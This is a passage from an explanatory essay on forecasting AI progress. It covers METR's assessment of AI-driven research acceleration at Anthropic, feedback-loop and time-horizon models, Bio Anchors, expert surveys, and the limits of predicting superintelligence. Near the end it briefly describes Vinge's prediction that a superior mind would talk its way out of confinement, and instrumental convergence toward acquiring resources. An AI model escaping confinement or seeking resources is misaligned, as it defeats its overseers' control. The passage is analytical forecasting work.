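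METR (2026) had made similar complaints in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. People outside the company report smaller gains. In a survey of 349 technical workers, summarized on *研究*, the Chinese version of METR's research page, respondents put the change in the value of their work at a median of 1.4 to 2 times. Even that may be too high, because the developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

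OpenAI reports that its own agents still fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff give them. These figures are easier to believe because they are less flattering. The company nevertheless says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence is the assessment of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to the extracts that thezvi reproduces, the material they saw included test scores and forecasts for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code volumes and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees.

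The main measurement is that progress on Anthropic's capability index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. METR's central estimate for the company's pace on well-specified tasks in general was similar, at about twice the earlier rate, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Its staff disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

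METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed 80% of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72. Without AI's help the pace would have been about 1.18, so on these numbers AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast.

This is much less than the staff's twelvefold figure, but both could be right. Under the bottleneck formula, AI that made 41% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged would raise total output 1.6-fold. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant and seldom through fully autonomous work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agrees with much of the assessment. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he describes METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important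 contributions to model training on its own.

The full report ran to about 100 pages, but Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking much of the reasoning, including the basis for METR's tentative conclusion that no major bottleneck is near. McCandlish defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. METR takes no payment for such work, but it depends on AI companies for access to their models and data.

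The result matters for Anthropic's own rules, which set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that the company plans to have much stronger security and internal monitoring by then. In August, Anthropic said its models had not reached that point. METR read both the public and private versions of the August report and thought the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that, a few days before METR published, Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its definition. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it already has.

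Whether she is right depends on the 80%. Total progress has roughly doubled, but if only AI's contribution counts, the central figures give 1.6, which is less than two. The uncertainty is large enough that either answer could be right.

Few forecasters expected this acceleration. Thezvi writes that METR's team did not expect substantial acceleration and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Anthropic's estimates rose from at least 1.5 times in the document for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5, and METR then estimated 1.9. These estimates came within weeks of each other, but they don't show that the pace rose from week to week. METR's figure is higher than 1.7 because it includes newer, unreleased models.

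### AI or larger inputs?

The economists Imas and Garicano attribute much of the faster progress to faster growth in spending and other inputs, and critics of METR's report have offered a similar explanation. According to Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, some critics observed that Anthropic's capabilities seem to follow spending on computing power, which is growing even faster.

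METR says it is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computing power. This answers only part of the objection, because research also uses computing power to run experiments and AI agents, and growth in that computing power could have sped up. Rodriguez adds that a burst of hiring, a store of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted. METR's detailed case for that is redacted.

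In the model, when growth is steady, the exponential growth rate of efficiency is proportional to that of research effort. A company that had been tripling its research effort every year would have to start multiplying it by nine every year to permanently double the pace of efficiency growth. That is a lot even for an AI company, which makes a lasting acceleration from spending alone less likely.

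A temporary acceleration needs far less. Suppose β is 1 and a company suddenly doubles its research effort, by buying chips or giving everyone an AI assistant, and effort then grows at its old rate. Progress doubles at first, then slows towards its old rate as ideas get harder to find. The company's efficiency approaches twice what it would otherwise have been. If efficiency had been growing 3.5-fold a year, that is a lead of less than seven months. One year of fast progress at Anthropic could be the early part of such a jump. It would then be mostly due to AI, as METR believes, but would not be the start of an explosion.

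OpenAI's public models show no comparable change. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the company's best score on the public index rose by about 15 points a year, in line with the trend since 2024. OpenAI also uses AI heavily in its research, so if AI assistance reliably doubled the pace of progress, its scores should have risen faster too. But OpenAI's unreleased models may be further ahead of its public ones than they used to be, as Anthropic's appear to be. Another possibility is that Anthropic was behind and has been catching up, in which case part of its acceleration will end when it has caught up.

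In spring 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview gave the first sign of an acceleration at Anthropic, Todd considered the feedback explanation but did not believe it. METR's evidence has since made it considerably more likely. AI is probably speeding up Anthropic's research by a substantial factor, but the estimate of that factor is based on one company, one index and a single year.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

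Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on the gains that AI engineers report. The feedback from AI progress to AI research is therefore probably too weak to sustain itself at present, but they think it has been getting stronger and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

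A rough calculation shows where a threshold of this size could come from. Better methods, rather than more computing power, account for a little over half of the index's growth, or about eight points a year. If companies have tripled their research effort each year to get those eight points, each point has taken about 15% more effort than the last, since 1.15 to the eighth power is about three. For progress to continue without extra people or chips, each point has to make research at least 15% more productive.

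The comparison is sensitive to its assumptions. If effort had only doubled each year, each point would have required 9% more effort than the last, and the threshold would equal the current estimate. If better methods had contributed only five points a year, the threshold would be about 25%. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and that the stock of chips grew about 3.3-fold. Tripling is therefore a reasonable guess, but nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their spending.

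The 9% is also uncertain, because it relies on the kind of self-report that METR distrusts. If engineers overstate their gains, the loop is further from sustaining itself. Naam is more sceptical in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*. From his own reading of the data, he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while the figures of Cunningham and colleagues imply only about 1.6 times. Naam concedes that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

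Both estimates are compatible with METR's. METR measured how fast Anthropic is improving while its budget and staff grow. To test whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, a company would have to stop growing both, and no AI company has tried that.

Even a self-sustaining loop might produce only narrow gains. AI could keep the loop going by becoming extremely good at optimising algorithms and at other tasks that computers can check, while improving much more slowly at most economically valuable work. METR's finding applies to well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show whether the gains would be narrow or broad. A forecaster who applied the 1.9 to law, management or economic growth would be assuming that the gains carry over.

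### Forecasts of full automation

Forecasts of when AI will do all AI research differ by about five years. In a comment quoted by thezvi, Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation perhaps by the end of that year. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its own successor with no human involvement. In February 2026, Kwa described a simple eight-parameter model that put 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

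Kwa's forecast is the oldest and predates most of the evidence from Anthropic, so part of the gap may be out of date. Todd's forecast extrapolates the share of tasks that AI does. Any such forecast is weak because AI probably takes over the easiest tasks first, so the share can rise quickly through the middle and then take years to cover the last 10%. Under the bottleneck formula, those last tasks also determine how much faster the whole process becomes.

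Forecasters could correctly predict when AI research will be fully automated and still not know how much that would speed up AI progress. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling on the American government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research. The policy institute IFP examined their case and found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but found that how much this would speed up capabilities is much less well understood.

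The effects on the world are even harder to turn into questions. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, researchers asked about a threefold acceleration of AI progress. They were so unsure of its effects that they used broad proxies, such as unprecedented changes in world energy consumption and the risk of a Covid-scale disaster.

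### Forecasting when the pace may change again

Because nobody knows the strength of the loop, a forecaster does better with several cases than with one fitted curve. For Anthropic from October 2026, three simple ones are that its pace falls back to the old rate, stays at 1.9 times that rate, or rises by the same factor again each year. The table gives the progress in each case, measured in years at the old rate:

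| | Pace falls back | Pace stays at 1.9 | Pace rises 1.9-fold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 1 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| After two years | 2 | 3.8 | 10.5 |

Small differences in the assumed loop affect the forecast more here than errors in measuring today's models. The cases are far apart after one year, so the results for 2027 should help tell them apart, unlike the first doublings in the earlier example. Growth close to the old rate would suggest the recent burst was a one-off gain from adopting AI tools or from catching up. Growth well above 1.9 times the old rate, without a matching surge in spending, would be strong evidence that the loop is producing further speedups.

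Forecasters can't separate those explanations without numbers that companies rarely publish. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how research spending is divided among people, data, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces. METR saw data on several of these at Anthropic, but outsiders still have to forecast mainly from the scores of released models. Those scores would show a change in pace only after a company had been working with better models for months.

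## Can the date of human-level AI be read off the trends?

A trend gives a date for human-level AI only if the forecaster knows what level on the trend counts as human. She needs both a rate of progress and a threshold. If a time horizon of h₀ hours doubles every T months, it reaches a threshold of H hours after t months:

t = T × log₂(H / h₀)

She can measure T by testing models, and recent estimates mostly range from three to seven months. But nobody can measure H before human-level AI exists, and forecasters' guesses range from a month of work to many years.

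### A month, a year or ten years of work

In spring 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Starting from 16 hours, these are the waiting times for three possible thresholds:

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months (mid-2027) | 24 months (spring 2028) |
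| One year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months (summer 2028) | 49 months (spring 2030) |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | 41 months (autumn 2029) | 72 months (spring 2032) |

Choosing the one-month threshold assumes people can split longer projects into month-long pieces and give each to a model. Choosing ten years assumes some work depends on knowledge a person builds up over many years. Moving from the lowest threshold to the highest delays the forecast date by 28 months at the faster rate and 48 at the slower one, whereas switching from the faster rate to the slower one delays it by 10 to 31 months.

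The forecast date also depends on the required success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. With that gap, requiring 80% success instead of 50% would delay reaching any threshold by 14 months at the faster rate, or by about nine months with the more usual fivefold gap.

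METR projected in 2025 that AI would reach a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031 (Infobae, *Inteligencia artificial*, 2025), and some readers took this for a forecast of general AI within five years. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected that METR's study had little to do with general AI, except as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The study still has little to do with general AI, because a month of well-defined software work is not everything a skilled person can do at a computer. But horizons have grown faster than METR projected, which weakens the study as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

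### Bio Anchors

One way around the problem is to base the threshold on biology. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, did this in a 2020 report usually called Bio Anchors. She estimated how much computing power developers could use to train a model in each future year, and compared it with estimates of how much they would need, based on the human brain.

Her lowest estimate of the requirement was about 10²⁴ operations, roughly what a brain performs while a person grows up (10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years). Her highest was about 10⁴¹, the number performed by all animals' nervous systems during evolution. She weighted these and several estimates in between, then found the year when developers would probably have enough computation. The median was around 2050.

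GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time, had taken about 10²³ operations to train. That was within a factor of ten of the lowest estimate, but GPT-3 was nowhere near human level. The highest estimate was 10¹⁷ times the lowest, so the report's date depended heavily on the weight given to each estimate, which Cotra had to choose by judgement.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander credits Ajeya Cotra with foreseeing that computing power would drive AI progress. She was also nearly right about how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper. Her biggest error was about algorithms. She expected better methods to make each unit of computing power about 30% more effective every year, but John Crox, using Epoch AI's data in a 2025 review of a later version of her model, put the gain at 200%.

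Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, in which the computing power needed to match an older model halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate for human-level AI because researchers could work directly on image recognition, while nobody could yet train and test a human-level system. Later research found that progress is about ten times faster on hard tasks, where researchers have more room to improve, than on easy ones. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her forecasting model.

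The forecast date depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose computing power for the largest training run grows 3.6-fold each year, as in Epoch AI's data. If algorithms improve by 30% a year, effective computing power grows 4.7-fold a year, and a ten-billion-fold gap takes 15 years to close. If they improve by 200% a year, it takes less than ten.

Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 by 2022. In 2023 Tom Davidson added AI's contribution to AI research to the model, which moved its date from 2053 to 2043. Astral Codex Ten considers even 2043 late, and says current opinion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s, except among people who expect today's methods to fail.

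So the known error in Bio Anchors was in the rate, which five years of data were enough to expose. The threshold can't be checked the same way, because no amount of data on existing models can show whether 10³⁰ or 10³⁵ operations would be enough for human-level AI. Astral Codex Ten describes the biological estimates as fitting how far AI seems to have come and how far it still has to go, but this is an impression, and people who follow AI closely have very different ones.

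### Horizons, coding speed and revenue

The AI Futures Project looks for a threshold in AI's usefulness instead of comparing AI with the brain. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project estimates the date of this milestone in three ways.

The oldest approach uses METR's time horizons. The AI Futures Project reported in April 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, so more than a third of the shift may have come from his new guess about the threshold.

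By August, the AI Futures Project had concluded that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and that perhaps no finite horizon does. An AI that matched people on projects of every length would have an infinite horizon relative to theirs. To get there, the horizon would have to double faster and faster, and forecasters disagree about how much the doublings will speed up. If the first doubling took four months and each one after it took 10% less time than the last, the horizon would reach the ten-year threshold in 26 months, instead of 41 with a constant doubling time.

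The project now prefers a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In the simple version, the uplift minus one grows exponentially. If u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at the threshold and T is the doubling time, the wait is:

t = T × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

In August, Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the threshold. On those estimates, the threshold is 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, away, which is around May 2028. Raising the threshold to 32, the figure in the project's full model, adds less than four months, so the choice of threshold matters much less here than it does for horizons.

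But today's uplift is harder to measure than today's horizon. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from METR's trial with developers, as roughly a lower bound. Anthropic's staff survey in April gave 4. With the other numbers unchanged, the wait is 44 months starting from 1.04 and 13 months starting from 4. The doubling time also relies partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose answers rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That rise implies a doubling time of about two months. The project lengthened it to about 3.5 months because one unusually strong model accounted for part of the rise. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

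The third method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the project extrapolates that relationship to the revenue expected of a company with an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers. If revenue grows sixfold a year, a tenfold error in the revenue threshold moves the date by about 15 months.

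All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for each method. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but accept that they may have favoured their existing views without noticing.

The forecasters then adjust the model's results, and the project acknowledged in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that its final forecasts rest only partly on modelling. Brendan Halstead, for example, thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Earlier versions also show how much the choice of model matters. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Eli Lifland's horizon model gave a median of 2027 for a superhuman coder in April 2025. An update the following month moved the median to 2029 and widened his 80% interval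 from 2025–2039 to 2026–2052.

### The project's dates after METR's report

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, brought the dates forward again on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. They now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028. Only this second milestone is close to human-level AI, and it is stricter than most definitions of that term.

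Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. They are therefore forecasts of what is technically possible, and anyone who expects a pause or strict regulation should give later dates.

The update gets its dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher from several calculations:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate for November 2026 | February 2027 |
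| Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

For the first row, the forecasters kept only the simulated futures in which AI already speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. That figure is calculated from METR's rounded estimate that the pace had doubled. The same calculation gave 1.6 when it started from METR's measured 1.9-fold pace. The low and high ends of METR's range would give factors of 1.2 and 2.1.

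Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, an acceleration this large by November had less than a 4% chance. This suggests that the model was wrong somewhere, and filtering its futures does not correct any other mistakes in it. When Lifland and colleagues also required the acceleration to have been only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted progress was slower. They looked for the cause of the model's error but reached no strong conclusions, and they warned that they had written the update quickly.

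Lifland's median forecast moved from about 2030 to 2027 in three months, largely because of one report on one company. Thezvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. The evidence is important, but a forecast that moves this far so quickly could easily move again.

### Surveys and forecasting sites

Other groups give dates from 2028 to the next century:

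| Forecast | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" (July 2026) | One system passes a Turing test, a language test and a school mathematics test, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" (July 2026) | One system passes a harder Turing test, two sets of exam and programming questions, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
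| Forecasting Research Institute's experts (spring 2026) | AI beats the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey of researchers (2023) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Same survey | Machines could carry out every occupation | 2116 |

The wording of the institute's definition comes from Jason Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026). The 2050 date is also conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that such AI exists, and the panel's median estimate of the chance of that was 80%. A forecaster who gave both median answers would see only a 40% chance by 2050, so the panel is more doubtful than the date alone suggests.

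The date forecast for Metaculus's first question may reflect its particular tests more than general AI. Current models can easily do school mathematics, so the date may depend largely on when somebody arranges the Turing test and the video game. The second question includes robotics, because one of its tests involves a model car. The institute's definition leaves robotics out, so physical work can't explain why its date is later.

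Some prominent forecasts have no checkable definition. Lee notes that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" without explaining what would count as AGI. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to make the prediction more precise before arguing that it would probably fail.

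### The effect of wording

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys machine-learning researchers, has asked about both tasks and occupations since 2016. The figures here come from Karnofsky, in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, for the first survey and from Sarma and colleagues for the others:

| Survey | Machines better at every task | Every occupation automatable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
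| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. Different researchers answered the two questions, so no one had to reconcile the two dates. Perhaps researchers pictured separate technical problems when asked about tasks, and nurses and judges when asked about occupations. In 2016, researchers also expected machines to take over AI research in about 2104, more than 40 years after they expected machines to be better than people at every task. Karnofsky concludes that the researchers hadn't thought very hard about the questions.

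Some of the 10-to-15-year framing effect comes from how the survey asks for probabilities. Half of the respondents name the year by which an event is 50% likely to have happened, and the other half give the probability that it will happen by a fixed year. The second group's answers imply later dates.

These effects make a survey's median unreliable as a date, but they don't explain why it changes. Between 2022 and 2023, ChatGPT became famous and the median date by which AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier, even though the survey's wording stayed the same. The change probably reflects what researchers had learned, but it also shows that they weren't firmly committed to the earlier date.

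### Human level is not a single point

Karnofsky compares his kind of forecast to heating water. The water shows no sign of bubbling at 150°F, but anyone watching the thermometer can predict that it will boil at 212°F. That prediction is possible because people know the boiling point and agree on how to measure temperature. For AI, he found no scale of ability that experts would accept without fierce dispute.

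One reason is that machines learn things in a different order from people. They beat the best chess players in 1997, long before they could reliably tell dogs from cats. Their abilities are uneven even within software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on programming tasks that are easy to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on typical tasks inside AI companies than on METR's. The same model's horizon can therefore vary by a factor of 40 to 60 depending on the kind of programming. If horizons double every four months, they would pass a given threshold about two years earlier on the easy-to-check tasks than on the typical company tasks.

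Definitions of human-level AI treat this unevenness differently. Under a test of average ability, strength in mathematics can make up for weak memory, while a definition that includes "every task" isn't met until the last ability arrives. Suppose human-level AI requires ten abilities and each has a 90% chance of arriving by 2035. The chance of having all ten by then is 35% if they arrive independently and 90% if they always arrive together. The real figure is probably in between, since one advance often improves several abilities.

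Estimates of how far AI has come are no safer to extrapolate. On Dan Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, a straight line through the scores of GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025 reaches 100% in early 2029. In the 2010s the economist Robin Hanson asked AI researchers he knew how far their own fields had moved towards human level in 20 years. They typically answered 5 to 10%, and he projected that the rest would take two to four centuries. The projections differ partly because those researchers were describing the same technology before its fastest growth, and partly because the result depends on the scale. If AI improves by doublings, a horizon that has reached a tenth of its threshold needs 3.3 more doublings to reach it, however many years the first tenth took.

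### Agreement on next year, disagreement by decades

Forecasters agree much more closely about next year's benchmark scores than about the arrival of general AI. In summer 2025, for example, the institute's experts and the public gave median forecasts for the year-end FrontierMath score that were only four percentage points apart. But Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often disagree widely about when general AI will arrive.

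Someone whose median date for human-level AI is 2050 must think it fairly likely that the trend will slow sharply, or that human-level AI needs something the horizon doesn't measure, such as the ability to keep learning on the job. A higher threshold on the same trend can't explain a date that late. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months, it would double 41 times between spring 2026 and spring 2050, growing from 16 hours to about 19 billion years of full-time work.

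A modest disagreement about whether current methods will lead to human-level AI can separate two median forecasts by more than 17 years. Suppose Ruth and Karl agree that if current methods succeed, human-level AI will arrive between the start of 2027 and the start of 2032, with all dates equally likely. If current methods fall short, they expect it in the 60 years after that, again with all dates equally likely. Ruth gives current methods a 55% chance of success and Karl gives them 30%. Her median is mid-2031 and his is early 2049.

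Ruth and Karl could make the same forecast for every benchmark in 2027. Good scores that year would then do little to settle their disagreement, because both expect them. They would learn more from progress on work where models now score near zero, especially work that computers can't check.

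## Why is superintelligence harder to forecast than the next few years?

Ruth and Karl would at least find out whose date for human-level AI was closer, because people could compare a machine's work with their own. That comparison would help much less with superintelligence. Some writers conclude that nobody can predict what would follow its arrival. Others think some outcomes are easier to predict than the steps leading to them, and a few doubt that the idea of superintelligence makes sense.

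### Good and Vinge on the limit of prediction

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) thought the first such machine would probably use "vast artificial neural circuitry", as today's leading models do. But he declined to forecast how later machines would work, because machines would design all of them. He asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

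*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) extends this doubt from the machines to the whole world around them. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can try out ideas in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argues that machines that did the same at much higher speed would be as far beyond people as people are beyond other animals. He calls their arrival a singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

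Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* gives a more logical version of this argument. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. So a weaker player can't predict them all. This is close to a proof, but it only rules out predicting every move. A weaker player can still predict many of them, and perhaps the result.

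Vinge's argument also depends on the kind of superior mind that arrives. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. A mind a million times faster than a person's would do a year's thinking in 32 seconds. Forecasters can say something about the weak kind, because its work should resemble what a capable person would produce with far more time. To illustrate how the strong kind differs, Vinge asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to a human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence was about the weak kind. If so, that speculation would be a poor guide to the strong kind.

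The dates Good and Vinge gave are no reason to trust their foresight. Good believed an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, so his window has four years left. He expected that if it was never going to come, hardware improvements would level off in the early 2000s because engineers would fail to automate the design of ever more complex chips. Processor clock speeds did stall around 2005, but mainly because of heat, and total computing power kept growing.

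Vinge also thought some things beyond the singularity could be predicted. He predicted that competition would defeat any ban on building superintelligent machines, and that a much faster mind would eventually talk its way out of confinement. In the second case, he predicted the outcome without predicting how the machine would persuade people to release it.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

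Eliezer Yudkowsky developed a theory about predictions of that kind. In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, he imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart. He can only guess that either player will make the move that looks best to him, Yudkowsky, so he would predict the same moves for both. He still expects Kasparov to win, and the result of the game can show whether he was right.

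His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident they will arrive. He needs to know only that his friend wants to get him there, can plan a route and knows the city.

Arbital shows how this differs from ordinary uncertainty. Suppose an observer gives a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The observer's forecast for the next move is the same for both programs. But if Deep Blue makes a move that seemed unlikely, its opponent should worry, because Deep Blue has probably found something good, whereas an opponent who sees RandomBlue make the same move can relax. Knowing that a player is competent therefore adds information that a list of move probabilities doesn't contain.

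The argument works well when its conditions hold, but if Yudkowsky did not know where his friend was going, he could not predict her destination. He could still predict that she would buy fuel before the tank was empty, because nearly every destination requires it. Nick Bostrom and others apply the same reasoning to AI under the name instrumental convergence, the claim that many goals require the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources. Arbital concludes that people may be more certain of a superior agent's methods than of its goals. Its example is an alien machine whose purpose nobody knows, but whose superconducting cables obviously carry power.

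This lets a forecaster predict something about superintelligence even if she doesn't know its goals. But the prediction assumes that the system pursues some goal persistently. If the system answered questions and then stopped, she would have much less reason to expect it to gather resources.

Chess is also a favourable example for the argument, because both players start with equal forces and the rules never change. A grandmaster who starts without a queen may lose to a good amateur. No intelligence can beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, and Arbital accepts that superhuman play is impossible in games that simple. How confidently we can predict the winner therefore depends on the starting position and how much skill matters, as well as on who is cleverer. Forecasters disagree about the starting position and the importance of skill in a contest between people and a superintelligence.

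### What a height on the graph means

Yudkowsky now works with Nate Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why they avoid forecasting from trend lines. It accepts that a line that has been steady for years will often continue for another year or two, but says it is hard to know what will happen in the world when the line reaches a given height. For example, a forecaster might accurately project a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, and still not know how well the model will play chess.

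This objection is strongest against measures like perplexity, which have no direct meaning outside the test. Some other scales do better. Chess ratings use a formula named after the physicist Arpad Elo, in which a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score, counting a draw as half a win, of:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In chess, an Elo rating lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%, 400 points gives 91% and 800 gives 99%. The formula still works when both players are far better than any person, because programs can play each other. So a forecaster who projects a chess program's rating also knows roughly how well it will score against other players.

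Nothing comparable exists for intelligence in general. Forecasters can convert the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons, but they fitted the conversion to models already tested. Using it for superintelligence means extrapolating both the trend and what points on it mean. The AI Futures Project had this problem well below superintelligence, when it could not determine what time horizon an Automated Coder would need.

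The MIRI authors call questions of timing "hard calls" and say their book concentrates on a few "easy calls". The argument about heights can't support those easy calls by itself, because if nobody knows which height is dangerous, the danger could be close or very far away. Their confidence about the outcome has to come from the chess argument and further claims about what an AI would want.

### What short-range forecasts have

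A forecaster working on next year's scores has several advantages that a forecaster of superintelligence lacks:

| | Next year's benchmark scores | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Many models every year | None |
| Comparable past cases | Earlier models on similar tests | Disputed analogies, such as the Industrial Revolution |
| Correction of mistakes | Within months | Perhaps too late to matter |
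| Scoring | People know the right answers | People may be unable to tell which answer is better |

The scoring problem would remain even if someone built a superintelligence and let evaluators test it. Suppose model A gives a better answer than model B on 80% of questions, and a human judge picks the better answer with probability q. The judge will then prefer A this often:

observed wins = 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q)

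If model A gives a better answer than model B on 80% of questions, a judge who is right 90% of the time prefers A on 74% of them. If the answers are so advanced that she is right only 60% of the time, she prefers A on only 56%. If she can only guess, she prefers A on 50%, and A appears no better than B. A measured plateau could therefore mean that the models had stopped improving or that the judges could no longer tell which answers were better.

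Some tests still work above human level. Computers can check formal proofs, programs can compete with each other, and engineers can measure whether a battery holds more charge. But these tests cover only part of what people mean by intelligence. Nobody can check a proposed constitution this way, because people may disagree about the goal and have to wait decades for the results.

### Fast and gradual takeoff

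How much a forecaster could learn before superintelligence arrives depends on the speed of "takeoff", the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarises his three cases. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one.

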